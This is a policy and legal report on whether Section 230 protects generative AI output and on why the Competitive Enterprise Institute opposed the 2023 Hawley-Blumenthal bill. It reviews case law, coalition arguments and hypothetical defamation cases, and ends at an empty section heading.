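# The Competitive Enterprise Institute on Section 230 and liability for generative AI

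## What is Section 230, and what is the Competitive Enterprise Institute?

Section 230 (47 U.S.C. 230) is a 1996 US federal statute that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content somebody else supplied. Congress wrote it with message boards in mind. If a Facebook post defames someone, that person can generally sue whoever wrote it but not Facebook. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) is a free-market policy organisation in Washington. In 2023 it opposed a Senate bill, S. 1993, that would have withdrawn this protection from generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces new text or images at a user's request. The dispute is partly about who is legally the author of the software's output, and partly about what happens to a company that loses the protection.

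### The problem before 1996

American defamation law has long treated publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper is liable for a libel it prints, much as the writer is, while a newsstand that sells the paper is liable only if the owner knew or had reason to know about the libel. When online message boards became popular in the early 1990s, judges had to decide whether the companies running them were more like publishers or distributors.

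They gave two answers, which together penalised moderation. David Inserra recounts both cases in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230* (2026). He is a fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank allied with CEI on this issue, so his policy conclusions are those of an advocate, but both sides agree on the case history.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), an online news publication sued CompuServe, an early online service, over statements in a rival newsletter that CompuServe carried. A federal court dismissed the case, holding that CompuServe was a distributor and had no reason to know of the statements. Once somebody complained, however, a service had reason to know and risked liability if it left the material up. Services therefore had a legal incentive to know as little as possible about what they hosted.

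Four years later, a New York court ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. A user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president of fraud. (The president pleaded guilty to financial crimes in 1999.) Unlike CompuServe, Prodigy wanted to be a family-oriented service, so it had content guidelines and could remove posts that broke them. The court held that this was "editorial control" and made Prodigy legally responsible for what its users posted.

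So a service that tried to moderate its boards became liable for whatever it missed, while one that did nothing was treated more leniently. Inserra calls this by its common name, the "moderator's dilemma". Two House members, Republican Chris Cox and Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 as an amendment to remove the dilemma, and Congress passed it as part of the Communications Decency Act, a law aimed mainly at indecent material online. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down most of that Act as a violation of the First Amendment, but Section 230 survived.

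### What the statute protects

The central provision, 230(c)(1), is a 26-word sentence that bars courts from treating the provider or user of an interactive computer service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider".

"Interactive computer service" is a broad term that covers any service giving multiple users access to a server. *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff, lists Facebook, Google and Amazon as examples. Most of the litigation is about the other term, "information content provider", which the U.S. Congress' *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". One piece of content can therefore have several providers.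 A website that helps to develop a user's post becomes a provider of that post alongside the user and loses protection for it, but not for everything else on the site.

A separate provision, 230(c)(2)(A), directly reverses *Stratton Oakmont*. It frees a service from liability for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material that the service considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. This provision applies when a user complains that a service removed their post. It is less relevant to AI outputs, where the complaint is usually about what the AI produced.

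Section 230 gives no defence against federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims. Because copyright is intellectual property, copyright suits against AI companies fall outside the Section 230 dispute.

The first major case on the new law, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), settled how strong the protection would be. An anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised merchandise celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran received many angry and threatening calls. AOL took posts down when he complained, but new ones kept appearing, and he sued the company for not doing enough. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that he was trying to hold AOL responsible as the publisher of words it had not written. After the ruling, a complaint could no longer make a service liable, as it could after *Cubby*.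 The judges feared that services facing a possible lawsuit over every message might "severely restrict the number and type of messages posted", and defenders of the statute have made the same argument ever since.

Later courts turned the rule into a three-part test, which Inserra traces to *Barnes v. Yahoo!*. A judge will dismiss the case if the defendant is an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the claim rests on content the defendant did not create. The third condition is the hardest for a chatbot to meet.

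### The material contribution test

Almost every website arranges or edits the content its users supply, for example by sorting posts, shortening them or putting them in a template. Section 230 would protect very little if any of this counted as "development", but if none of it did, a site could help a customer create an illegal advertisement and escape liability for it.

In 2008, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out the material contribution test that many courts now use. The case involved Roommates.com, a site for finding roommates, which fair-housing groups had accused of housing discrimination. Under the test, a service loses Section 230 protection if it materially contributed to what is allegedly unlawful about the content, but helping to produce or display the content is not enough by itself.

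The court applied the test to the site feature by feature. Section 230 protected Roommates.com for its open text box, where users described the roommate they wanted, because the box did nothing to bring about any discriminatory comments they might write. The site had also designed search and email systems that limited the listings a subscriber could see by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the site for these systems because the site itself had contributed to the alleged discrimination.

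Courts applied the test to whole businesses in two other cases in the Congressional Research Service briefing. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man searched for his own name on Google and found an entry that wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case of indecency with a child. Google's software had removed spaces from the source text and changed its font, but Google kept its protection because those changes had not contributed to the defamatory meaning. Accusearch, a website that sold information from private telephone records, lost its protection when the Federal Trade Commission sued. It had paid other people to obtain the records so that it could publish them, and publishing them was itself illegal.

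The amount of processing a company does is therefore a poor guide to the outcome. Google's systems handle far more text than Accusearch ever did. Judges look for a link between what the company did and the particular legal wrong, which the Congressional Research Service calls a "highly fact-specific" inquiry. In December 2023, the Service also noted that the Supreme Court had never interpreted Section 230. Lower courts developed the test around websites where a human user had typed the disputed words.

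### What a plaintiff still has to prove

A company that loses Section 230 protection loses a defence, but the person suing must still prove that the company did something the law forbids. The Congressional Research Service says this explicitly, though people easily overlook it in political arguments about "immunity".

Lawsuits over AI outputs will often allege a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. One tort is defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Another is negligence, in which the plaintiff has to show that the defendant's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if it took reasonable care. For example, a firm that blasts rock with dynamite has to pay for a neighbour's cracked wall however careful it was. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable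 for harm from defective products, whether the defect is in the design or in a single badly made item. Courts usually apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, but many judge designs by a standard close to reasonable care.

The choice of claim can also determine whether Section 230 applies, because the statute only blocks claims that treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker. A plaintiff who alleges that an app's design is dangerous, and says little about the words on the screen, is trying to avoid the statute.

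A website can lose Section 230 immunity and still win its case, as Roommates.com did. The 2008 ruling denied the site part of its immunity, so the housing claims went ahead, and the case later returned to the Ninth Circuit. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com, LLC*, Chief Judge Kozinski (2012) considered whether the government can limit whom people choose to share their homes with. The court concluded that the Fair Housing Act does not apply to the choice of a roommate.

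Brannon and Holmes (2024), two attorneys at the Congressional Research Service, write in *Section 230* that if Congress repealed all or part of the statute, the First Amendment might still block some claims over a service's decisions to host or restrict other people's speech. They think it would probably protect less than Section 230 does now.

Without Section 230's immunity, a company certainly loses the early dismissal that the law provides. Inserra, drawing on a 2019 report by Engine, a group that supports start-ups, estimates that a motion to dismiss costs roughly $15,000 to $40,000, and sometimes as much as $80,000. If the case goes on to discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, and then to trial, it can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. These figures come from an interested party, since the start-ups Engine supports benefit from the immunity. But they do explain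 why a firm that expects to win may still settle, and why a company might care about Section 230 even if it thinks it has done nothing wrong.

### The Competitive Enterprise Institute

Fred L. Smith Jr. launched the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) on March 14, 1984. According to *CEI Full History*, its first offices were in the kitchen he shared with his wife Fran, who sat on the original board. CEI campaigns for less regulation across most of the economy, from energy and finance to labour and telecommunications, and much of its public reputation comes from its opposition to climate regulation. Its stated aim, in *Our Mission*, is to "reform America's unaccountable regulatory state". Its staff publish research, meet legislators, file comments with federal agencies, bring lawsuits and join coalitions with other groups. These coalitions affect how to read CEI's record on AI, because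 a signature on a shared letter commits CEI to a position without showing which of the arguments its own analysts would have made.

CEI is a tax-exempt charity that accepts no government grants and has no endowment. It depends each year on individuals, foundations and corporations, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Donate to CEI*. US law does not oblige such charities to publish their donors' names, and the public picture is patchy and rather old:

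- SEJ's *Competitive Enterprise Institute*, a profile by the Society of Environmental Journalists, cites CEI's own 2004 programme for a split of 52 percent from foundations and 31 percent from corporations. The programme did not identify individual donors.
- InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, puts contributions and grants at $7.1 million in 2018.
- EBSCO's *Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI)*, a reference entry, names Exxon Mobil and Pfizer as corporate sponsors. The Exxon money may be long gone: DeSmog's *Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI)*, a hostile profile by a website that tracks opponents of climate policy, counts at least $2.1 million from the oil company since 1997 but adds that the funding reportedly stopped in 2006.

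None of this shows how much, if anything, technology companies give to the institute. Its board has links to conservative and libertarian philanthropy. The chairman, Richard Tren, was a programme officer at the Searle Freedom Trust, a grant-making foundation, until December 2025.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) does its technology work through its Center for Technology and Innovation. CEI says this work includes net neutrality, antitrust, content moderation and "allowing AI to reach its full potential to benefit mankind", which suggests that it starts from a favorable view of AI.

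Jessica Melugin has been the centre's most visible writer. Her subjects include antitrust, online privacy, social media and AI, and newspapers quote her on Section 230. Alex Reinauer, a research fellow with a law degree, covers technology policy and antitrust. His recent pieces discuss the Kids Online Safety Act and a California bill on wearable recording devices. Clyde Wayne Crews approaches the subject through his broader work on regulation. His biography published by the Committee on House Administration (2024) lists privacy and online security among his interests, but he is best known for *Ten Thousand Commandments*, an annual survey of federal rules.

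It is unclear who runs the centre now. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's biography of her, Melugin "was the director", but the organisation's technology and staff pages both list her as director, and the staff page shows no successor.

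## Does Section 230 cover what a generative AI produces, and what has CEI said?

CEI does not appear to have said publicly whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes, though its staff write often for newspapers and magazines and one of them may have discussed it there. The closest it has come to taking a position is signing a letter to Senate leaders, dated December 11, 2023, that opposed S. 1993. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, organised the letter, which was also signed by groups as different as the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Prosperity.

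The letter's signatories took no side on whether Section 230 covers generative AI. They wrote that "even proponents of Section 230 disagree on whether and to what extent" it protects AI companies, according to the copy posted by the R Street Institute (2023), another free-market group that signed. Some supporters think the protection logically extends to AI outputs. Others, including those who wrote the statute, think a company whose tool generates new content has helped develop it and is responsible for it. Still others think protection depends on how someone used the tool. The signatories added that the courts had not yet ruled.

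The signatories would have struggled to agree on anything firmer. One of them, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, employed Jess Miers, a lawyer who had published a detailed argument that March that Section 230 covers generative AI. R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* had just described S. 1993 as a bill to "eliminate Section 230 protections for generative AI", which implies that those protections exist. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that also signed, now says a company has no protection when its AI fabricates something harmful. CEI's signature is compatible with any of these views.

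### CEI's own publications

CEI's own papers don't answer the question. In October 2023, four months after the senators introduced S. 1993, James Broughel wrote CEI's *Rules for Robots*, a paper on how to judge proposals for AI regulation. He remarked that "clear legal boundaries" would probably be needed on who owns AI-generated content and who is responsible for "AI-associated liability", so he seems to have thought the liability question was unsettled. But the remark comes in a paragraph about intellectual property, which Section 230 does not cover.

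In May 2024, CEI led its own coalition against a draft House bill to end Section 230. The coalition's letter, *CEI Leads Coalition Against Section 230 Repeal or Replace* (2024), doesn't mention AI. *Online speech* (2025), the Section 230 chapter in CEI's January 2025 agenda for Congress, urges members to oppose every repeal effort but doesn't mention AI either. The preceding chapter, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), doesn't discuss Section 230 or liability for outputs. Jessica Melugin is listed as an expert for both chapters, so a lack of communication between separate teams is unlikely to explain the omission.

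Later in 2025, Melugin and Alex Reinauer responded on CEI's behalf to a White House request for ideas on removing rules that hold back AI. In *CEI comments on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, they asked for federal preemption of state AI regulation and wrote mostly about antitrust. They did not mention Section 230.

CEI's general defence of Section 230 suggests how it might reason about generative AI, but could support either conclusion. In its 2025 agenda, CEI describes Section 230 as a shield that puts responsibility on "the speaker of content instead of the host". In its 2024 letter, it objects to making companies liable for speech "that is not their own". These principles favour protecting a chatbot's maker if it is a host, but holding it responsible if it is the speaker. CEI's opposition to S. 1993 doesn't settle which it is, since CEI could think both that the bill is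 badly drafted and that Section 230 never protected AI companies.

### The case for coverage

In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*, Miers accepts that the hard part is meeting the requirement that somebody else provided the content. She argues that ChatGPT is much like the open text box that kept its protection in *Roommates.com*. She says it produces nothing until a user types a request, and OpenAI tries to block unlawful requests rather than encouraging them.

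She then compares chatbots with search engines. Courts have protected Google's automatically generated snippets, as in *O'Kroley*, and in *Obado v. Magedson* a court protected suggested search terms that linked a man's name with the word "criminal". She says a language model does something similar on a larger scale when it predicts a reasonable continuation of the user's text from patterns in public writing. Rearranging other people's material with an algorithm has not usually made a website its author.

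The autocomplete case, *Obado*, helps her less than it appears to. The court reasoned that the suggestions showed only that "other websites and users" had already connected the plaintiff's name with those terms. But a chatbot can accuse someone of a crime that no website or user has ever connected with them, in which case the company is not passing along a third party's information.

Miers seems to have seen the difficulty. In a reply to a reader under the article, she said that the argument based on remixed web content "isn't the strongest" and that the better argument is that the user who writes the prompt creates the content. She was less sure what would happen once an AI acted without human prompting. The prompt argument also weakens as the prompt gets shorter, because a user who asks "who is this person?" provides very little of the content, unlike one who dictates an accusation.

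She also acknowledges that a company that hard-coded unlawful answers would probably lose protection, and that courts have allowed some claims about dangerous product design to proceed despite Section 230. More recently, at a panel reported by Andre Hiroki, she warned that a blanket rule excluding AI could also affect the ranking, sorting and editing of other people's content. This concern is narrower, and easier to share for people who think a company is responsible for what its chatbot makes up.

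### Does S. 1993 show that AI was already protected?

Ronald Bailey, in the libertarian magazine Reason (2023), saw support for Miers in the Senate bill. He asked why Hawley and Blumenthal would amend Section 230 if it did not already shield AI companies. Above the Law's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* contains the same inference.

The bill's text gives some support to Bailey's conclusion. The long title of the *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2023) states its purpose as "to waive immunity under section 230", and people normally waive something that exists. But *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), the announcement from Senator Hawley's office, says the bill "would clarify" that the immunity does not apply. Legislators often write bills to remove a doubt, particularly when the alternative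 is years of litigation. Axios' *First look* (2023), a news report published the day the senators introduced the bill, concluded, contrary to Bailey, that the bill strengthened the argument against coverage.

Bailey's inference is therefore weak. The sponsors may have believed that AI companies were protected, or only feared that a judge might say so. Either way, what two senators believed in 2023 is poor evidence of what Congress enacted in 1996.

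### The case against coverage

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the law in 1996, disagree with Miers. Cox said in a May 2023 Marketplace interview, *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots*, that its protection does not extend to AI chatbots, and Wyden has taken the same view. They reason that a generative tool makes new content, so the company behind it is responsible for developing that content at least "in part", in the statute's words. Their opinion isn't decisive either, because courts interpret the words Congress passed, not what the sponsors say 27 years later. But it follows the text quite closely, since one piece of content can have several providers under the statute.

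Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, reached the same legal conclusion in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (2023). He thinks ChatGPT is a co-creator of its outputs and could therefore count as an information content provider. Unlike many who hold this view, he worries about its consequences. In a passage that Miers quotes, he predicts that without protection companies would "narrow the scope and scale of deployment dramatically", and that small firms would suffer most because they cannot pay legal bills the way Google and Microsoft can. Miers and Perault have much the same fears about lawsuits but disagree about how current law applies. Much of the commentary on AI and Section 230 fails to separate the question of what harm lawsuits would do from the question of what the law now covers.

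Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the issue in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about algorithms that recommend other people's content. In remarks reported by GZERO Media, he suggested that an AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting or digesting existing content, and that Section 230 does not protect what it writes. His comment, made during oral argument to explore a different problem, is not binding, but it suggests that an AI company could not count on a conservative justice to accept the comparison with search engines.

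Several organisations that usually favour light regulation of technology also doubt that chatbots are fully covered. Ashley Johnson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told a reporter in May 2023 that AI output "probably won't be considered covered" (ITIF, 2023). She thought it would be very hard for a company to argue that it had no hand in text its system generated. The James Madison Institute (2025), a free-market group in Florida, accepts that language models can materially contribute to unlawful speech, though it thinks such cases are narrow. R Street, by contrast, writes as though protection exists, so the views of CEI's political allies are not a reliable guide to its own.

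Someone libelled in a Facebook post can at least sue its author. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, points out in Reason that immunity for libels made up by an AI would leave a gap in liability, because the company would be immune and the user who asked an innocent question would have done nothing wrong. Defenders of Section 230, including CEI, usually describe it as a rule that puts responsibility on the right person, but in this case no one would be responsible.

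### One false accusation, three ways

EFF's *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026), a one-page briefing, places cases on a spectrum. Harmful content that comes from the user is at the protected end, and content to which the company materially contributed in a harmful way is at the other. EFF says a tool that fabricates harmful content isn't protected, but one that only gathers existing information, as a search engine does, keeps its protection even if the information is defamatory, because someone had already published it. Output that blends the user's input with the AI's falls in a grey area between the two ends.

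Suppose Maria Ortiz owns a bakery and has never committed a crime. A former employee tells a chatbot that she was convicted of tax fraud and asks it to turn this into a well-written online review. The chatbot fixes the grammar and makes the tone more persuasive. Under the material contribution test, Section 230 should normally protect the company that runs the chatbot, because the accusation was already false and defamatory before the chatbot edited it, but Ortiz can still sue the employee.

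The coalition letter is less neutral about this kind of case than about coverage in general. Its signatories imagined a musician who supplies libellous lyrics for an AI tool to sing, and objected that under S. 1993 the tool's provider "could lose immunity", so they evidently thought it already had some. The protection would still have limits. If the chatbot added that Ortiz had also stolen her employees' wages, the company would have contributed a new defamatory claim, and it would be hard to blame the user for it.

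Now suppose a customer asks the chatbot, "Who owns this bakery?", and it answers that the owner is Maria Ortiz, who was convicted of tax fraud. Nobody has written this before. The customer's question caused the answer but contributed nothing to what makes the answer defamatory. EFF would treat the AI as the creator and deny the company protection. Miers could reply that the chatbot acted only because a user prompted it, but her argument is weakest here because the statute protects a company from liability for information provided by *another* provider, and it is difficult to say who that other provider would be.

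Even if the company lost its protection, Ortiz would still have to prove it was at fault, which may be hard when no employee knew what the software would write.

In the third version, a newspaper reports that Ortiz testified at someone else's tax fraud trial, and a search engine's AI summary says that she was convicted. The software introduced the error when it condensed the article, so the search company probably counts as a developer of the false claim. The company would have a good argument for protection if the newspaper had made the false claim and the summary had repeated it accurately.

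The company's best reply would be to cite *O'Kroley*, but in that case Google's software had not written a new sentence with a new meaning. A summary could also mix up two women called Maria Ortiz by joining accurate, sourced sentences about each of them, so that only the combination would be false. A judge could reasonably call that either display or development.

In *Beyond the Search Bar*, lawyers Jake Gray and Abbey Block write that AI search tools blur the line between a search engine, which typically provides links, and a content creator, and that AI summaries may expose companies to more liability than ordinary results do. If so, a company could take on legal risk by replacing a list of links with an AI summary, even if both drew on the same pages.

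The answer can also differ from one company to another. If a customer copies the chatbot's invented accusation onto Facebook, Meta is hosting something a user posted, which is the situation Section 230 was written for. The answer is less clear when a platform builds another company's model into its own service. GZERO Media notes that courts will have to decide whether any protection covers only the model's creator or also businesses that use it.

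### What the courts have decided

No US court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a company from a claim over its chatbot's output. Fortune (2025) reported in October 2025 that no court had ruled on the question. An undated article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, says only that no court has explicitly extended the immunity to generative AI. The article argues that none should, because third parties had supplied the underlying speech in the cases where courts expanded Section 230, such as those over dating profiles or terrorist recruitment posts. In 2026 the EFF was still waiting for courts to clarify the law.

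One reason for the silence is that defendants have not always raised the defence. Fortune reported that, as of October 2025, Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, had not invoked Section 230 in the lawsuits over harm to young users. In one of those lawsuits, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, the judge said the service's owner, Character Technologies, had not shown why the chatbot's output should count as speech. That remark concerned free speech, so it doesn't show how the judge would have read Section 230.

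A defendant may have tactical reasons not to invoke Section 230. To use it, a company has to argue that somebody else provided the chatbot's words, which is hard to reconcile with claiming them as the company's own protected expression. The argument also does little against a claim that the product was badly designed. But these are guesses about strategy, and a company's failure to raise the defence doesn't mean a court would reject it.

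Foreign decisions are of limited help. A Munich court ruled in 2026 on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results, but it was not interpreting Section 230.

The debate in Washington is proceeding without a court ruling. Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026 that Congress should phase out Section 230 and should not repeat its mistakes by shielding AI companies. EFF wants Congress to hold off because it thinks judges deciding real cases will draw a better line than legislators could in advance.

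## Why did CEI oppose the 2023 Hawley–Blumenthal bill?

CEI signed the coalition letter of December 11, 2023, which TechFreedom organised, but does not appear to have published its own reasons for opposing S. 1993. The letter is therefore the best guide to CEI's objections, though it doesn't show which of the arguments CEI would have made alone.

The fullest list of signatories is in CCIA's *S. 1993 Coalition Letter* (2023), the copy on the website of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. It names fourteen organisations:

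- **Free-market groups:** CEI, Americans for Prosperity, the R Street Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance.
- **Civil liberties groups:** the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression.
- **Trade groups:** CCIA itself, Chamber of Progress and the Software & Information Industry Association.
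- **Others:** TechFreedom, the Association of Research Libraries and the Copia Institute.

Joshua Levine of the American Action Forum signed as an individual. CEI is on every version, but the R Street Institute's copy lists ten organisations and TechFreedom's announcement lists thirteen, probably because groups kept joining. CCIA (2023) announced on December 12 that it had signed.

### What the bill would have changed

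The Senate bill, titled *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934*, is about a page long and would have added two paragraphs to Section 230. The first, 230(e)(6), would have removed the section's protection from the provider of an interactive computer service for any civil claim or criminal charge, under federal or state law, if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. The second, 230(f)(5), defined generative AI as any AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides.

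The bill would have removed Section 230 protection only from providers. Users would have kept theirs, for example when sharing somebody else's post. A website would also have kept its protection for a fake image that a user made with another company's tool, because the website had neither used nor provided the AI.

The bill would have kept Section 230(c)(2)(A), which covers removing objectionable material in good faith, but not 230(c)(2)(B), which protects companies that give others the technical means to block it. A company selling a parental filter that runs on a language model could therefore have lost that protection, even though Hawley promoted the bill as a way to protect children. The coalition letter doesn't mention this.

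### The sponsors' case and the Senate floor

When the senators introduced the bill in June 2023, their main example was deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. Senator Hawley's office said that companies "complicit in this process should be held accountable in court", and Hawley said that victims "deserve their day in court". Blumenthal said AI companies should take responsibility for the business decisions they make while developing products.

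The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day, and ProPublica's page tracking it, *S.1993*, records no formal action after that. In December Hawley tried to bypass the committee by asking for unanimous consent, which passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, objected on December 13. He was the only senator to object on the floor, according to Communications Daily's *Davidson Wants NTIA to Focus on Pragmatic, Law-Based AI Solutions* (2023).

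Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* quotes the exchange at length. Mike Masnick, who wrote the article, also runs the Copia Institute, which signed the letter. Cruz complained that no committee had debated or heard testimony on the bill. He also said that American AI start-ups had attracted over $38 billion that year, more than 14 times the Chinese figure, and that he did not want to risk that lead. Hawley reminded him that he had once favoured simply letting people sue big technology companies, and asked why AI should be different. Cruz replied that he still liked liability as a tool but wanted it "focused" and "targeted", and that "unleashing trial lawyers" on every AI company was not prudent.

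It is unclear whether the letter influenced Cruz. He shared the signatories' fear that repealing Section 230 would lead to more censorship. But he also wanted to take its protection away from companies that "censor" their users, whereas the signatories wanted to keep moderation decisions protected.

S. 1993 expired with that Congress in January 2025, and no senator appears to have reintroduced it under the same name. Its central idea has reappeared in other bills. The Deepfake Liability Act, a House bill from December 2025, would exempt AI-generated content from Section 230, according to *Deepfake Liability Act*, a summary by the Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry trade group. By autumn 2026 Hawley was promoting a bill on liability for attacks by AI agents, Roll Call reported in *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

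### Autocorrect and the musician

The signatories mainly objected that the bill covered far too much. They said its definition could include predictive text, autocorrect and perhaps spellcheckers. NetChoice, another technology trade group, had made a similar complaint in a June statement, *Lawmakers’ Rush to Introduce AI Regulation Produces Poorly Drafted Legislation*.

The objection to the bill's definition was largely right. Predictive text produces words from what a person has typed, and the bill sets no minimum level of sophistication. A traditional spellchecker is less clearly covered, since picking a word from a dictionary is hardly "novel". But a company that replaced it with a language model would fall within the definition even if users noticed no difference, because the test is what the system *can* do. The objection has become stronger since 2023, as companies have built language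 models into ordinary features.

The signatories' broader argument, that the bill would make any website that offers such a tool liable for "virtually all content" on it, is less convincing. The bill defines generative AI by what a tool can do, but a company loses protection only if the conduct behind the legal claim involves that tool. If someone writes a libelous Facebook post without AI, the natural reading is that Facebook keeps its protection, even if it also offers an image generator. The signatories' reading becomes more plausible if Facebook used a language model to decide who saw the post, because distributing the post is the conduct behind the claim. A judge would have to decide how much involvement is enough, and the bill gives no guidance.

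The signatories' best example is a musician who writes libellous lyrics and has an AI tool sing them. S. 1993 would have removed the tool provider's protection simply because the song involved the provision of generative AI, even though the musician wrote every defamatory word. Under the material contribution test, which depends on who made the content unlawful, the provider would have a strong case for keeping its protection.

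### Moderation by AI

According to the signatories, Section 230(c)(1) usually ends lawsuits over moderation. If a service removed a post that GPT-4 had flagged, the removal would involve generative AI, so under the bill the service could no longer rely on (c)(1). It would have to show that it acted in good faith under (c)(2)(A), which is harder to do before the two sides have exchanged evidence. The signatories wondered how anyone could prove the "good faith" of an AI.

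This mostly follows from the text, although the signatories overstated the effect when they said services could no longer get these suits dismissed early. Inserra notes that the relatively few courts to interpret the good-faith provision have generally supported a service's right to remove content. A user whose post is removed may also have no valid legal claim. The signatories' argument that OpenAI might lose protection merely because it had used GPT-4 to help draft a content policy seems doubtful, since the policy is only indirectly connected to the decision to remove a particular post.

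The letter only hints at a more serious problem. Suppose an AI moderator reviews a defamatory post and wrongly leaves it up. The person defamed sues, arguing that the service used generative AI in deciding to keep the post. Section 230(c)(2)(A) would not protect the service, because it covers only decisions to restrict material. A service that screened posts with AI could then be worse off than one that didn't screen them at all, which is the moderator's dilemma that Congress passed Section 230 to remove.

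### State laws and censorship

Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it, including state criminal laws. S. 1993 would have lifted that preemption wherever generative AI was involved. The signatories pointed to a Texas bill from March 2023 that would have made it a crime to provide information on how to obtain abortion-inducing drugs. The bill would also have allowed lawsuits against services that let Texans see such material. The signatories warned that states would pass similar laws against other speech their lawmakers disliked, from LGBTQ content to hate speech.

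The bill's reference to claims under "Federal or State law" supports the basic point. But the signatories assumed that Texas could have applied its laws to posts by anyone on any service that offers AI tools, which again depends on their broad reading of "involves". They also said little about the First Amendment, which would still have protected much of this speech. Even so, a small website might remove lawful material rather than pay to defend it against a state government.

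This argument is close to CEI's own request in 2025 for federal preemption of state AI regulation.

### Deep pockets and the person who reposts a libel

The signatories also predicted that plaintiffs would sue AI companies instead of the people who misuse their tools, because the companies have more money. That is plausible. Their claim that this would encourage people to misuse AI is weaker, because someone who asks a chatbot to write something libelous does not collect the damages and can still be sued.

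The letter cites an article by the R Street Institute. In its example, a user tells ChatGPT to assume that the actor Tony Danza hates puppies and to invent a reason. ChatGPT makes up an allergy and labels the answer as fiction, but the user copies the claim without the label. According to the article, the bill would "introduce liability" for OpenAI. More precisely, it would remove one of OpenAI's defences. OpenAI could still argue that it had published an obvious fiction and that the user had turned it into a libel.

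The signatories described a malicious user who manipulates ChatGPT into defaming someone and then reposts the answer. They said the user could be immune while OpenAI was liable, because the bill removed protection only from providers. But a user who manipulates a chatbot into producing a libel has helped create it, at least "in part", so Section 230 shouldn't protect that user anyway.

The argument is stronger for someone who had no role in the original answer. Suppose a chatbot falsely says that Maria Ortiz was convicted of tax fraud, and a rival baker who knows the claim is false shares the answer online. The rival would probably be immune as a user passing on information from another provider. However, if Cox and Wyden are right that AI companies are already responsible for what their chatbots make up, S. 1993 would not have created this mismatch, because current law already holds the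 company responsible while protecting the rival.

### Does removing a defence create a new liability?

Hawley's main reply to critics was that his bill contained no regulation and no new standards. He told the Senate that it "just says that these huge companies can be liable like any other ...". He was right that S. 1993 created no new legal wrong, and plaintiffs would still have had to prove their claims.

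Hawley gave the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot telling a journalist that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife. Masnick asked what law that would break, and it is hard to think of one. The journalist would probably lose a lawsuit with or without Section 230.

Whether the bill would have put AI companies on the same terms as "any other company" depends on the comparison. Section 230 does treat online services better than print, since a newspaper can be liable for a libel in a reader's letter, while a website usually isn't liable for one in a reader's comment. But it also protects small forums and individual users, though Hawley implied that the protection was reserved for huge companies. Masnick objected that the bill would give a website using AI less protection than a competitor that didn't use it, even when a user had written the disputed words.

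The reply therefore answers the claim that AI companies would automatically be liable, but not the complaint that the bill removed the defence in the wrong cases.

### Would a narrower bill have met the objections?

Congress could have removed protection only when a service's AI materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. A company whose chatbot invented Ortiz's conviction would then lose protection, but the company whose tool sang the musician's lyrics would keep it, as would a website that used AI to flag or rank a user's post. States could apply their laws to harmful material that an AI made up, but they would gain no new power over what users write.

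Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants AI companies held accountable, draws a similar line. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he told senators that Section 230 may still protect a platform that hosts users' AI-generated posts, but should not protect the company behind a model from claims over the model's own output. His distinction is easier to apply in clear cases than when a user supplies an accusation and a chatbot rewrites it.

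Either version would address most of the letter's objections about breadth. Chamber of Progress might still have objected, given Miers's view that Section 230 already covers chatbots. The signatories asked Congress for "nuanced, precise legislation", so they had not ruled out every bill. CEI has not said whether it would accept a narrower bill.

Under a narrower bill, companies would still struggle to end weak lawsuits before anyone has to investigate the facts, because whether a company made a material contribution depends on those facts.

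### The cost of defending a lawsuit

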